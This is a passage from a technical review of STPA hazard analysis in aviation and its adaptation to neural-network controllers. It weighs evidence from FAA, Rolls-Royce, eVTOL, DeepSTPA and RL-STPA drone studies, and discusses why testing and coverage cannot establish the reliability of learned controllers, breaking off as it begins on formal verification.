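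Workshop participants learned STPA and then applied it, in groups and alone, to real systems that had already gone through the standard assessments. The organisers compared the participants' findings with the accepted ones before revealing what had gone wrong with those systems in service, which neither the participants nor the original teams had known.

That last step is the best part of the design because it measures both methods against an outside standard. According to the report, participants found real flaws that professional teams had overlooked. But the report does not list those flaws or state how many participants found each one. It also does not give the number of false alarms, meaning dangers that participants described but engineers could rule out.

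Most of the published results are survey answers. On each question, more than two thirds of respondents agreed, and all participants said that STPA gave them a stronger way to identify and document assumptions about people and automation. The answers about the 737 MAX, which mostly favoured STPA, deserve the least weight because everyone already knew how the aircraft had crashed and some of those asked had missed part of the discussion.

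Neither author was neutral, since Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA. The participants had less obvious reason to favour STPA, and most knew the older methods from their own work. One participant said a main insight was that a certified aircraft system can behave unsafely while working as intended. Another mentioned how many staff a good analysis needs.

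The report lists other limits. Nobody tried STPA on a full certification project, the participants did not cover every relevant speciality, and their answers do not bind their agencies. About 70 other FAA staff had given similar answers after three earlier training classes, though one of them was unsure how a regulator would use the method directly.

### Checking an analysis against later events

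A table in an appendix to the FAA report summarises 60 uses of STPA in aviation. Thomas and Van Houdt call the table a selection, and very few of the summaries mention a drawback, so the number of favourable entries is weak evidence for STPA. A few of the studies are worth examining for their design.

In 2020 Thomas compared STPA with fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis on a cooling system with automatic controls and human operators. Separate teams of experienced practitioners each used one method. Incidents had occurred after the real system went into operation, but the teams did not know about them. Only the STPA analysts identified the flaws behind the incidents, which included software that acted unsafely in certain conditions and unwritten assumptions about what the operators would do.

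This is a much fairer test than having one enthusiast apply all the methods in turn. But the chosen system had a history of software and operator problems, which suits STPA. If the incidents had started with a cracked pipe, the team listing component failures might have done best.

In 2014, Fletcher applied STPA to a Rolls-Royce engine control system that had already passed its standard assessments, independent reviews and two years of flight testing. Fletcher found a single cause that could produce a catastrophic failure, along with 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes.

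Meanwhile the FAA approved control systems with the same intended functions for other aircraft, whose makers had not used STPA. Twice, one of these systems shut down both engines of an aircraft in operation. Thomas and Van Houdt write that both events happened exactly as the earlier STPA had predicted. They add that the changes made after the second event, including new procedures and modified software, matched remedies the analysis had proposed years before.

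This is the closest thing in the literature to a successful forecast, and a forecast is better evidence than a reinterpretation after the event. It has two weaknesses. The systems that shut down the engines were similar but not identical to the one Fletcher analysed, so someone had to judge whether the scenarios matched, and that judgement comes from an advocate. A list of more than 30 causes is also more likely to contain a match than a list of three. Outsiders could resolve much of this by comparing the dated analysis with the investigators' findings.

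A third study in the appendix shows how a comparison can go wrong even with separate expert teams. Johnson, of MIT and the US Air Force, examined an uncrewed aircraft with software that detects and avoids other traffic. One team used STPA and the other used functional hazard assessment, in which analysts list an aircraft's functions, ask what happens if each one fails, and grade the result by severity.

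Johnson sorted the ways several controllers can fail to coordinate into nine categories. The functional hazard assessment covered none of the scenarios in five categories, which held about 45 per cent of all known scenarios, and missed 55 per cent of those in the other four. If both percentages refer to the same list, the older method found about a quarter of the scenarios (0.55 × 0.45).

The list behind this figure consisted of scenarios that STPA had identified, sorted by categories from a project to extend STPA, so STPA could hardly miss any of them. A list of component failures, such as worn bearings and broken wires, might have produced the opposite result. The figure does support the narrower claim that functional hazard assessment is poor at finding coordination problems, which is plausible because the method examines functions largely one at a time.

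### Wheel brakes, a stall warning and a model Airbus

Some comparisons examine how the methods work without scoring them against each other. In 2014 Fleming and Wilkinson, from MIT and Honeywell, used an aircraft's wheel brakes to compare STPA with ARP 4761, the aviation industry's standard safety assessment guidance. According to Thomas and Van Houdt's summary, Fleming and Wilkinson found that the standard process did not integrate human factors, left gaps in identifying unsafe software behaviour, and in practice relied on incorrect probabilities. A defender of ARP 4761 could blame the incorrect probabilities on engineers applying the guidance badly.

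In *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026), of India's National Aerospace Laboratories, applied three methods to one system and counted what each found. The system measures the angle of attack, shakes the control column when a stall is near, and pushes the column forward if the pilot does not respond. The functional hazard assessment gave eight failure conditions. The fault trees gave 12 minimal cut-sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident at the top of the tree, such as a failed angle-of-attack sensor together with a failed column pusher. STPA gave 31 unsafe control actions, and the team counted nine of these as critical hazards absent from the other two analyses.

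One of the nine illustrates the value of STPA well. If the sensor's signal is intermittent, the pusher may act too late, and an analyst who considers only complete component failures could easily overlook that.

The other example, an angle-of-attack error that the system does not announce to the pilots during extreme manoeuvres, is weaker. The functional hazard assessment already contained an unannounced angle-of-attack error and rated it catastrophic, so STPA may have added the manoeuvres, but the hazard was not new. The fault trees also covered only the two most severe events, so they could not have included the rest.

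A larger tally can even include bad advice, since each constraint counts as a finding whether or not it is sound. One of the safety constraints that the team derived from STPA requires the system to override the pilots when their inputs endanger safety. If the sensor reading were false, this rule could leave the crew fighting the software, as on the 737 MAX. Other constraints on the list, such as announcing sensor errors immediately, would reduce the danger.

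The team also scored each method on six qualities, including coverage, numerical rigour and ease of use. STPA got 24 out of 30, fault tree analysis 23 and functional hazard assessment 19. STPA's one-mark lead is weak evidence in its favour, because the gap is small and the team was scoring its own work. The scores are less useful than the team's recommendation to use functional hazard assessment to grade severity, fault trees to calculate probabilities, and STPA to write rules for the software.

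McCafferty and Bumgardner give a more balanced account than most in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*. They helped plan flight tests at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre for a remotely piloted 1:8.5-scale model of an Airbus A320, modified to fly on six electric motors. They usually used a test hazard analysis, a worksheet on which testers list what could go wrong, with causes, effects and precautions. With STPA, they examined 33 commands and found 73 unsafe control actions.

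Much of the benefit came from drawing the control structure. The team had mistaken an ethernet switch in the system diagram for a controller until the design engineers corrected them. Every member of the team also insisted that a roll command did not move the flaps. When they checked the documentation, the engineer who had programmed the controller acknowledged that the code did contain such a command, though he had left it disabled. A test crew that misunderstands its aircraft is in danger whatever method it uses, but mistakes like these would not appear in a count of hazards.

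McCafferty and Bumgardner also report drawbacks of STPA. It took significantly longer than the usual analysis, and they found it hard to identify specific hardware or software failures with it. They left out component failures, partly because other engineers had already analysed them. They also could not use STPA to determine whether the designers had chosen the right batteries. They judge that STPA is likely to identify more risks than the worksheet, but they did not run the two side by side and compare the number of risks each identified.

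### Why the counts are weak evidence

No one has a complete list of the hazards in an aircraft. An analyst who finds 31 may have found nearly all of them or only a tenth, and another who finds 12 may have found all the important ones. The items counted also differ, since a cut-set is a combination of failures and an unsafe control action is a command in a context. Analysts can split contexts as finely as they like. In the earlier waveoff example, "no waveoff when the landing area is blocked" could become three entries, for people, vehicles and animals, without improving safety.

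If a team spends twice as long on STPA as on a fault tree, the extra hours may also account for some of the extra findings. Doing STPA second can have the same effect. The Rolls-Royce analysis started after the standard one had finished, and so did a 2022 Boeing project on a system that moves an aircraft's controls during flight tests without pilot input. Boeing's engineers had already used the system for similar tests, but STPA still gave them new scenarios, software changes and procedures. Team members said they would not have caught these problems otherwise. They may well be right, but no second team took an equally fresh look with an older method.

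Some of the literature's enthusiasm for STPA also depends on how reviewers summarise earlier studies. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that numerous studies found STPA identified all the causes that older methods did, and more. It then cites a study of a car's forward collision avoidance system in which STPA found more software errors and failure modes and effects analysis found more component failures. That study concluded that the methods complement each other, which fits the Dutch team's experience better than the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do.

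A convincing trial would give separate teams the same documents and hours, and would check their findings against faults known to the organisers but not the teams. It would count false alarms, and people with no stake in any of the methods would decide which findings matched the known faults. The FAA evaluation and the cooling-system study each did part of this. Such a trial needs a system with a record of trouble in service, and few neural-network controllers have been in use long enough to have one. Organisers could plant faults instead, but the result would depend on which faults they thought of.

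### The dispute over probability

The most common objection to STPA is that it gives no probabilities, which would help an engineer with a limited budget choose which changes to make. Supporters reply that reliable numbers often do not exist, and one participant in the FAA evaluation called it misleading to put a number on human performance. Boeing's calculation for MCAS shows how a number can make a poor assumption seem sound.

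McCafferty and Bumgardner add a practical argument for not estimating probabilities. When their team stopped doing so, its members could no longer dismiss a scenario by saying that the operator would never do such a thing. They had to ask what circumstances might lead the operator to do it. A display showing the wrong speed, for example, often makes a seemingly stupid mistake look reasonable.

I think this argument supports leaving probability out of the search for scenarios, but not out of the decisions that follow, and the Dutch team did not manage to exclude it from theirs. They deleted one entry, about switching on the guidance computer too late, because it required a faulty start-up, a faulty handover, poor communication and an operator with no hands on the controls, all at once. They justified the deletion by a rule against chains of failures, but the usual reason for ignoring a long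 chain is that it is unlikely. The rule also fits poorly with STPA's purpose, since accidents like the one at Überlingen came from several ordinary lapses together.

Combining the methods, as Nanda and colleagues propose, solves part of the problem. Fault trees can supply figures for sensors and actuators with known failure rates, but not for the chance that a designer forgot a requirement, which is the kind of cause people use STPA to find. The findings may also be hard to combine. Thomas and Van Houdt report that engineers at the helicopter maker Bell planned to add their STPA results to the company's standard assessment, but found that functional hazard assessment could not represent some of the unsafe behaviour.

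### Ranking a long list

Without probabilities, a large analysis can produce more findings than anyone has time to deal with. Elizebeth and colleagues identified 317 unsafe control actions in their study of electric air taxis flying between London Heliport and Silverstone. Their control structure included the regulator, air traffic control, the landing sites, the operating company and the pilot.

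*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks unsafe control actions by multiplying two numbers. The first is the severity of the possible loss, which stakeholders graded from 1 to 20, with total loss of life at 20. The second is an impact factor, which the analysts gave each controller according to its height in the control structure, from 1 for the pilot to 6 for the regulator. If a landing site keeps an air taxi waiting until its battery runs out, the loss scores 20 and the landing site's factor is 3, so the result is 60.

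The multiplication can give a commercial loss a higher score than a potentially fatal one. A regulator who issues a certificate late scores 12 × 6 = 72, although the loss is only commercial. A pilot who is late in asking to land, while descending in poor visibility towards a busy aerodrome, scores 20 × 1 = 20, and people could die. El Badaoui and colleagues accept that using a single factor for each controller may misrepresent the influence of particular commands.

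A separate score from aviation experts corrects some of this. The experts rate each unsafe control action on how much it would disrupt operations, how critical it is, how hard it would be to notice and how many others it would affect. Under the heading "likelihood of occurrence", they also record whether existing regulations already deal with it, which reintroduces a rough yes-or-no probability. The experts' ratings make the pilot's late request much more urgent than the late certificate. A coloured grid then combines both scores, and 110 entries were rated high priority.

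Two of the experts ranked the same pair of entries in opposite orders. To deal with such disagreements, the researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they randomly varied each rating by up to 10 per cent, recalculated the ranking 1,000 times and averaged the results.

They say that the simulation reduces subjectivity. It shows which rankings would change if the ratings were slightly off, which is useful, but it cannot correct a rating that is badly wrong. If an expert rates a danger as 1 when it should be 3, the simulation will only try values between 0.9 and 1.1.

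In *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025) looked for causes of only the 110 high-priority entries, which alone led to 432 requirements. They merged duplicates, leaving 202, and scored each requirement with fixed weights: 0.4 for the type of remedy, 0.3 for whether current regulations lack it, and 0.15 each for low cost and quick implementation. Design changes that remove a cause score highest for type, and training and warning signs score lowest. They then multiplied each score by the priority of the unsafe control action that the requirement addresses.

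These weights are reasonable, but others would be too, and Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on only this one case. Some requirements also moved by more than five places between two runs of their simulation. The final list had 124 distinct high-priority requirements, and the team identified 56 of them as gaps in existing regulations, policies or procedures, which is few enough for a regulator to work through. But the other 207 unsafe control actions have had no causal analysis so far, and the ranking could have put a serious danger among them.

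### Skill and cost

Thomas and Van Houdt write that an STPA team typically needs a qualified facilitator, that its success is limited without one, and that becoming qualified usually takes years of experience on large projects. They also found that the FAA would benefit from having a few such facilitators on its staff. Specialists in older methods often need retraining, and reading papers or attending conferences is not enough.

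Every hazard-analysis method, including fault tree analysis, works better in skilled hands, but requiring a qualified facilitator makes STPA harder to test. Its supporters can blame the facilitator when a team misses a hazard and still credit the method when a team succeeds. A fair comparison would have to define a competent team in advance. McCafferty and Bumgardner felt ready to start after 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials, and their results were useful to their test programme, though a qualified facilitator might have objected to some of their shortcuts.

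STPA can find hazards faster than other methods and still take longer overall. The Dutch team needed significantly more time for STPA than for its usual analysis, whereas the defence company L3Harris reported in 2020 that STPA identified relevant hazards six times as fast as standard techniques. Both can be true because L3Harris was describing a rate. For example, a team that finds 60 hazards in ten hours works six times as fast as one that finds five in five hours, but it spends twice as long and has many more hazards to deal with afterwards.

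## Adapting the analysis to controllers that are learned

Most of the analyses described so far deal with software whose rules an engineer could read. A trained network has no such rules, so several teams have adapted STPA. Some versions keep nearly all of the method, while one drops the control structure.

### What changes at each step

The first step of the analysis, identifying the losses, hazards and safety constraints, stays the same, because a drone can hit a tree whether engineers wrote its controller or trained it. The outer control structure also stays the same, with the network sending commands down and receiving measurements, and the operator and the regulator above it.

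The four types of unsafe control action still apply to learned controllers, because they describe what a controller does rather than how it decides, but they are harder to use. A waveoff is a single command that the software either gives or does not. A network that steers an aircraft typically sends new values for roll, pitch and throttle many times a second, so it is always commanding something, and the danger usually lies in a wrong amount or a bad sequence. Analysts can group these values into manoeuvres such as "avoid the obstacle", but they have to decide where each manoeuvre ends, because the network has no such command.

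Finding the causes changes most. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives a stricter procedure for this step that shows where the difficulty lies. He sorts loss scenarios into four classes:

- The controller receives correct information and still gives an unsafe command.
- The controller receives wrong, late or missing information.
- The controller gives a safe command, but the machine receives something else.
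- The machine receives a safe command and behaves unsafely anyway.

Analysts can study bad sensors, garbled commands and faults in the controlled machine without examining the inside of the controller. They need to look inside only when the controller had correct information and still made a bad decision. For that case, Thomas lists what to examine, including the controller's responsibilities, its decision rule, its process model and how it updates that model. A neural network combines the rule, the process model and the updating in its weights, and its responsibilities are defined only by the reward or the training examples.

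For example, a network could learn the waveoff software's mistaken assumption about sideslip and crosswind from a simulator in which the two always rose together. Nobody would have chosen the assumption, so no document would record it and no reviewer could object to it. To find out why the network waved off, an analyst would have to examine the simulator, the training examples and the reward.

### Training as part of the control structure

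Few analysts had adapted STPA to learned controllers when Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed the field in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). They started with 144 publications and kept 31 that applied STPA to learning or autonomous systems. Only two of these, both about road vehicles, covered the system's development as well as its operation. None analyzed anything smaller than a whole component.

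DeepSTPA extends the control structure in two ways. First, it adds the stages of development, which for reinforcement learning are preparing the simulated environment, training, evaluation and deployment. In these stages the developers are controllers who choose the reward function, the scenarios and the training settings, and their feedback is the performance of the trained network. Second, it shows the network's layers as separate parts.

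Qi and colleagues tried DeepSTPA on a car's automatic emergency brake, controlled by a network trained with reinforcement learning. Ordinary STPA can find that the network fails to give the correct braking signal, and DeepSTPA traces that failure to unsafe actions by the developers, such as leaving a secondary goal out of the reward function or choosing a wrong training setting. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies the same idea to data, and counts producing a low-quality training dataset as an unsafe control action.

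Treating the developer who writes a reward function as a controller is a natural extension of STAMP. Leveson's control structures already include managers and legislators, and the developer affects braking more directly than either. But the entry "incomplete reward function design" would not meet the STPA handbook's requirements, because it gives no context. A reviewer could check an entry such as "the developer provides a reward function without a penalty for late braking when the car will drive on wet roads".

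The findings about layers are less convincing. One is that a layer that scans the camera image through a small window may miss detail because the window is too large or moves in steps that are too big. Another is that the network may misestimate the total future reward for each action. It picks the action with the highest estimate, so if it estimates 5 for coasting and 4 for braking, it coasts, even if the true value of coasting is −50 because the car will hit someone. Both faults are possible, but they are causes of unsafe commands, not unsafe commands themselves, and a machine-learning engineer would probably have thought of them without a hazard analysis. The remedies are just as general. One is to replay past experience during training, although Qi and colleagues' diagram of the training stage already includes a store for this.

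Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and causes, and STPA as "partial". Their baseline was other researchers' earlier analysis of an emergency braking system; they did not have a second team apply ordinary STPA to the same learned brake. They reasoned that a diagram with more commands leads to more unsafe control actions, which is almost true by definition. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more complex. This matters because, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), even ordinary STPA takes too long for rapid software development, and developers often lack the expertise to use it.

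### The Aerospace Corporation's trial

In *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) give the clearest example of training drawn as a control loop. They analysed office software that their employer, the Aerospace Corporation, uses to screen managers' weekly reports. One language model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone. A second compares them across customers and flags any that are at least 65 per cent similar, so that a person can check whether several space programmes share a problem, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base.

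In one of the 13 control structures, the model's developer is the controller and the tuning of the model is the controlled process. The developer applies tuning criteria and gets training results back. The developer's decision rule is the system's required false-alarm rate, and the process model is the rate achieved so far. An analyst can ask the usual questions about this loop. For instance, the developer may wrongly believe that the model meets its target if the test reports differ from the ones managers will write next year.

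Another of the 13 loops contains no AI. In it, the chief engineer's office instructs managers to report bad news, because the model cannot find a problem that nobody wrote down. An engineer who studied only the model would probably have missed this loop.

The analysis also includes a constraint on data drift, a gradual change in the inputs after training. To enforce it, people or software must monitor both the inputs and the results. The analysis thus treats the shift between training and use as a problem of missing feedback. Someone has to compare current inputs with the training data, and someone needs the authority to order retraining. The Moerdijk reactor lacked a similar feedback loop. Its catalyst changed over the years, but nobody repeated the original test.

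Crombie and Byrne report 69 loss scenarios that involve unsafe control actions, 86 other scenarios, and more than 100 mitigations. These totals are not very informative, because the breakdown of the 69 adds up to 83, and 39 of those come from applying the same three generic causes to each of the 13 structures. Many of the mitigations are ordinary good management, such as peer review and a maintenance plan. Those specific to AI include choosing suitable training data and monitoring the inputs.

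Crombie and Byrne had also begun to analyse a network that finds faint objects in infrared images for space tracking. This time they concentrated on the architecture more than on development, and found that the developers would need tools for analysing the statistics from the monitors on the network's inputs and outputs. Neither system steers anything. The trial shows that STPA can be applied to such systems, but not how many problems it catches, because they did not compare their results with another method or with problems that emerged later.

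### RL-STPA and a delivery drone

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) depart further from the original analysis in *RL-STPA*. They divide the mission into phases because they think a trained policy, the network's whole mapping from measurements to commands, cannot be divided into control elements. They train the network on the complete mission, because some of its behaviour depends on the whole task, but test it one phase at a time. Analysts identify the phases from the order of events, from expert advice, or by grouping situations in which the network's internal activity is similar.

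In each phase they disturb the controller's inputs, outputs and surroundings, and search a grid of settings for failures:

| Part disturbed | Disturbance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.5 |
| Sensors | Blocked field of view | 0 to 50% |
| Sensors | Delay | 0 to 5 frames |
| Actuators | Slow response | 0 to 5 time steps |
| Actuators | Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.5 |
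| Surroundings | Wind | 0 to 40 mph (about 18 m/s) |
| Surroundings | Fog density | 0 to 1 |
| Surroundings | Moving obstacles | No range given |

In response to the failures, the team limits where the controller may operate, or changes the reward and the training scenarios. The team then retrains the network and tests it again.

They demonstrated this with a simulated quadcopter, modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small research drone, that delivers a package through a forest. The drone must fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of its target. They trained it for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They identified three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing) and published results for obstacle avoidance.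 In these tests, the drone starts on one side of an obstacle and must reach a point the same distance away on the other side. For each condition with published flight paths, they ran 20 flights.

| Obstacle | Wind (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 | 55% |
| One tree | 18 | 40% |
| Three trees | 0 | 90% |

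Even with one tree and no wind, where every flight succeeded, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree. An ordinary evaluation might have reported only the 100 per cent success rate. Senczyszyn and colleagues noticed the problem because they had written down a separation constraint and measured whether the drone met it. This is their paper's best evidence for the value of STPA, and it comes from the step they left unchanged.

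It is harder to accept the paper's conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. One of the 20 flights at that wind speed broke the separation limit, which is the first hazard on the paper's list. Twenty flights is also a small sample. A drone that fails one time in ten would still complete 20 flights without a failure about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

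The team planned extra training of 3 million steps at each wind level and a reward penalty for flying too close to obstacles. It has not published results from this training, so nobody can yet tell whether feeding the hazards back into training made this drone safer. It also has not published results for the sensor and actuator disturbances. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee, may miss rare cases and depends on an accurate simulator.

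Some of their explanations also only restate the failure. For example, they attribute the failures among the three trees to avoidance that was too weak.

### One constraint, three causes

Suppose the drone passes a branch at 0.20 metres and so breaks the 0.25-metre constraint. The same near miss could have several causes.

One possible cause is that the sensor's distance readings arrive late. If the sensor takes 20 readings a second, a delay of five readings is a quarter of a second. At 15 metres per second, the drone covers 3.75 metres in that time, so it begins its turn much too close to the branch.

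In this scenario, the cause lies in the training data. The readings are correct and on time, but a wind of 9 metres per second pushes the drone sideways. The simulator never included strong wind, so the network did not learn to leave extra room.

The reward can cause a near miss even when the air is calm, the readings are correct, and the network met thousands of similar branches in training. Suppose the reward subtracts one point for each second of flight. For coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, it also subtracts 5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25 points, where d is the distance in metres. Senczyszyn and colleagues used this formula to score test flights. At 0.20 metres the penalty is 5 × 0.05 / 0.25 = 1 point. A wider path that takes two seconds longer loses two more points for time, so the near miss scores better.

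| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Repeat the flight with readings that arrive on time, and see whether the near miss disappears | A faster sensor, or a lower speed limit when readings are late |
| Training data | Repeat it without wind, and see whether the near miss disappears | Training in wind, and a ban on flying in strong wind until the network has passed new tests |
| Reward | Repeat it in calm air with perfect readings, and see whether the near miss remains | A larger penalty for closeness, or a separate mechanism that keeps the drone away from obstacles |

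Choosing the wrong remedy can waste months or make the problem worse. More training under the same reward would teach the drone to pass at 0.20 metres more reliably, and a better sensor would only make those passes more precise. The causes can also combine, since a late sensor reading matters more in a gust. In the published experiment, the close passes in calm air suggest a problem with the reward, though too little training could also cause them. The failures in strong wind suggest a gap in the training scenarios.

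### Controllers that change themselves in use

The drone's weights stay fixed after training, but Diemert and Weber extend STPA to systems that change their own behaviour during operation. They divide such a system into a managed part, which does the job, and a managing part, which monitors and changes the managed part. In their simplest example, the managed part keeps water hot, and the managing part switches between settings that determine how the heater's controller responds. Both parts belong in the control structure, because a bad change can cause a hazard even if the heater works perfectly.

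What analysts have to check depends on how much engineers can establish in advance:

| Type | Kind of change | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not affect safety functions | Whether the monitoring interferes with them, for example by using up processor time |
| I | A choice from options that are safe in all conditions | Whether the system could select or apply something else |
| II | A choice from options that are safe only in certain conditions | Whether its information about the conditions could be wrong or late |
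| III | Options that nobody has fixed or shown to be safe in advance | Whether its goals could conflict, and whether a fail-safe setting would take effect in time |

None of their examples is a neural network. A network that kept training in flight would probably be Type III, since engineers cannot examine weights that do not exist yet. Developers could avoid this by collecting data in flight, retraining on the ground and releasing each new version only after testing it.

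Diemert and Weber also analysed a wireless sensor network and an uncrewed underwater vehicle, both of which they class as Type III. For the underwater vehicle, they found 45 unsafe control actions and wrote 60 scenarios. In one, a sensor starts measuring more slowly. The managing part has wrong information about how speed affects the sensors' accuracy, so it chooses too high a speed and the vehicle records bad data. There were so many possible combinations that they wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action. They did not test whether their version of STPA finds more than ordinary STPA, or whether two teams using it would get similar results.

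### Whether the result is still a hazard analysis

Diemert and Weber say their extension is still STPA because they added to the steps without removing any. That argument would not apply to the method of Senczyszyn and colleagues, who use experiments to find loss scenarios "rather than analyzing the control structure".

A critic could reply that this is just testing. People use STPA to find dangers they had not thought of, but a grid search covers only the disturbances that someone put in the grid. The team found a weakness in wind because it had chosen to test wind. Near a greenhouse, the drone's laser might pass through the glass and measure the distance to something behind it. No setting for wind, fog or random noise would reveal that, however many tests the team ran.

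The name also matters in practice, because government bodies and large companies have begun to require STPA. Since March 2025 an industry standard, SAE J3307, has defined what counts as a compliant analysis. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, used it to audit a government project that was not producing the expected results. Of 70 items, 57 scored zero and none got full marks. The project team had used STPA's terms but skipped most of the required activities. The score may be harsh, because the standard did not exist when the project began and both auditors have a professional interest in STPA expertise. Even so, anyone who adapts STPA runs the same risk of keeping its terms while dropping most of its activities.

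Defenders of STPA can answer that the control structure still shows analysts where to look, even if they cannot see inside the network. Thomas's classes depend only on what enters and leaves each part of the loop. An analyst who asked how the distance reading could be wrong while the sensor was working normally might well think of glass. The drone study requires that a loss of separation be detected and acted on, but does not assign the task to any person or component. Drawing a control structure would have exposed that gap. Bowers and Thomas assumed that a network flying a real aircraft "could do anything at any time", and still found flaws in the system around it, including a remote pilot who had no direct indication of what the network was doing.

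This answer works well for everything around the network, but less well for the network itself. If the network could issue any command, the analysis gives no reason to expect one unsafe command more than another. Safety then depends entirely on the limits, monitors and people around the network. That may be enough for a small drone over an empty forest, where an operator can shut it down. An aircraft a few metres above a runway may have no harmless command to fall back on, so its engineers need to know what the network will do there. They can use STPA to decide which situations to examine and what to measure, but they have to study the network itself to find out how it behaves.

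## What testing and mathematical proof can show about a learned controller

A hazard analysis can produce a constraint such as "the on-board controller must not command a waveoff when fuel is too low for another approach". If the controller is a neural network, engineers still have to check whether it satisfies the constraint. They can run it many times and watch for violations, or they can treat it as a mathematical function and try to prove that no input causes a violation.

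### Counting hours without a failure

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn), which shrinks as λ grows, so a long clean record is evidence that λ is small. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have given a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3. After n failure-free hours, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. (One failure in that time would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.)

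A common target for critical flight controls is no more than one failure in a billion hours. To show this by testing, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years. Similarly, showing a rate of no more than one failure in N separate trials, such as flights or encounters, would take 3N trials without a failure.

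In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) applied the same exponential model to a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of about 114 years to produce a failure.

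One shortcut is to repair each error as testers find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after one repair to 0.08 per cent after six. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The shortcut suits a neural network even less, because retraining to repair one error can introduce others.

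The other shortcut is to run several separately written programs and take a vote on their outputs. If two controllers failed independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Each would need only 300,000 hours of testing. But Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates. Two networks trained on the same examples would probably share the gaps in those examples, much as Ariane 501's two inertial reference units ran the same program.

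A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 computers can cover three billion flight hours in 125 days, but the result applies only to the simulated aircraft. If the simulator leaves out a kind of icing that occurs once in a million flight hours, and the network crashes the aircraft in half of those encounters, the true failure rate is at least one in two million hours. That is 500 times the target, and no amount of flying in that simulator would reveal it.

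Other specialists are also pessimistic about testing alone. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be claimed scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, even though it recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, cite an estimate that autonomous control would need hundreds of billions of hours of testing, and turn instead to a separate mechanism that overrides the network.

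### Why covering the code says little

Besides counting hours of testing, software testers measure structural coverage, the share of the program that their tests have run. They check that every statement has run and that every branch has gone both ways. Coverage is useful for hand-written code because programmers tend to put different situations in different branches. For example, if no test has entered the branch for low fuel, the testers have not seen how the program handles low fuel.

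The code that runs a neural network has few such branches. It is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and applies a simple formula in the same way for every input, so one uneventful landing may execute nearly every line. The weights determine how the network's behavior changes in a gust, and coverage does not measure them.

A single unit in the network is a closer counterpart to a branch. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), so a positive input passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Each unit is therefore either active or inactive, and testers could require tests that put every unit in both states.

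A network small enough to check by hand shows why testing every unit in both its states, zero and positive, is still too weak. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two units. The first computes max(0, a − b), the second computes max(0, b − a), and the output is their sum. The tests (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) put both units in both states, so coverage is complete, and the output is 0.1 each time. If the output must never exceed 0.5, both tests pass, but the inputs (1, 0) give an output of 1.

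Ordinary code branches have the same weakness, since a branch can handle one value correctly and fail on another, but a reviewer can read the branch and see what it does with other values. Testing every combination of unit states would be a stricter standard. However, a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Turning a constraint into a formula

To prove a constraint, an engineer writes one condition on the network's inputs and another on its outputs. A program then looks for an input that meets the first condition and breaks the second. If it shows that none exists, the constraint holds for every input that meets the first condition, including those between the test points.

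For the waveoff, let f be the fuel reading, F the fuel needed for another approach, and x the full set of inputs. The network scores waving off as w(x) and landing as l(x), and chooses the option with the higher score. The constraint becomes w(x) < l(x) for every x with f < F. The program searches for an x with f < F and w(x) ≥ l(x).

The original constraint is about the fuel in the tank, but f is only the gauge reading, so a faulty gauge could lead to a waveoff on low fuel without contradicting the proof. In the earlier waveoff scenario, the software had no measurement of the wind on the ground, so an engineer could not have written "crosswind above the limit" as a condition on its inputs. Any proof about the network depends on assumptions about the sensors, which someone has to check separately.

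The two-unit network shows how the search works. Suppose the constraint is now that its output never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity can take:

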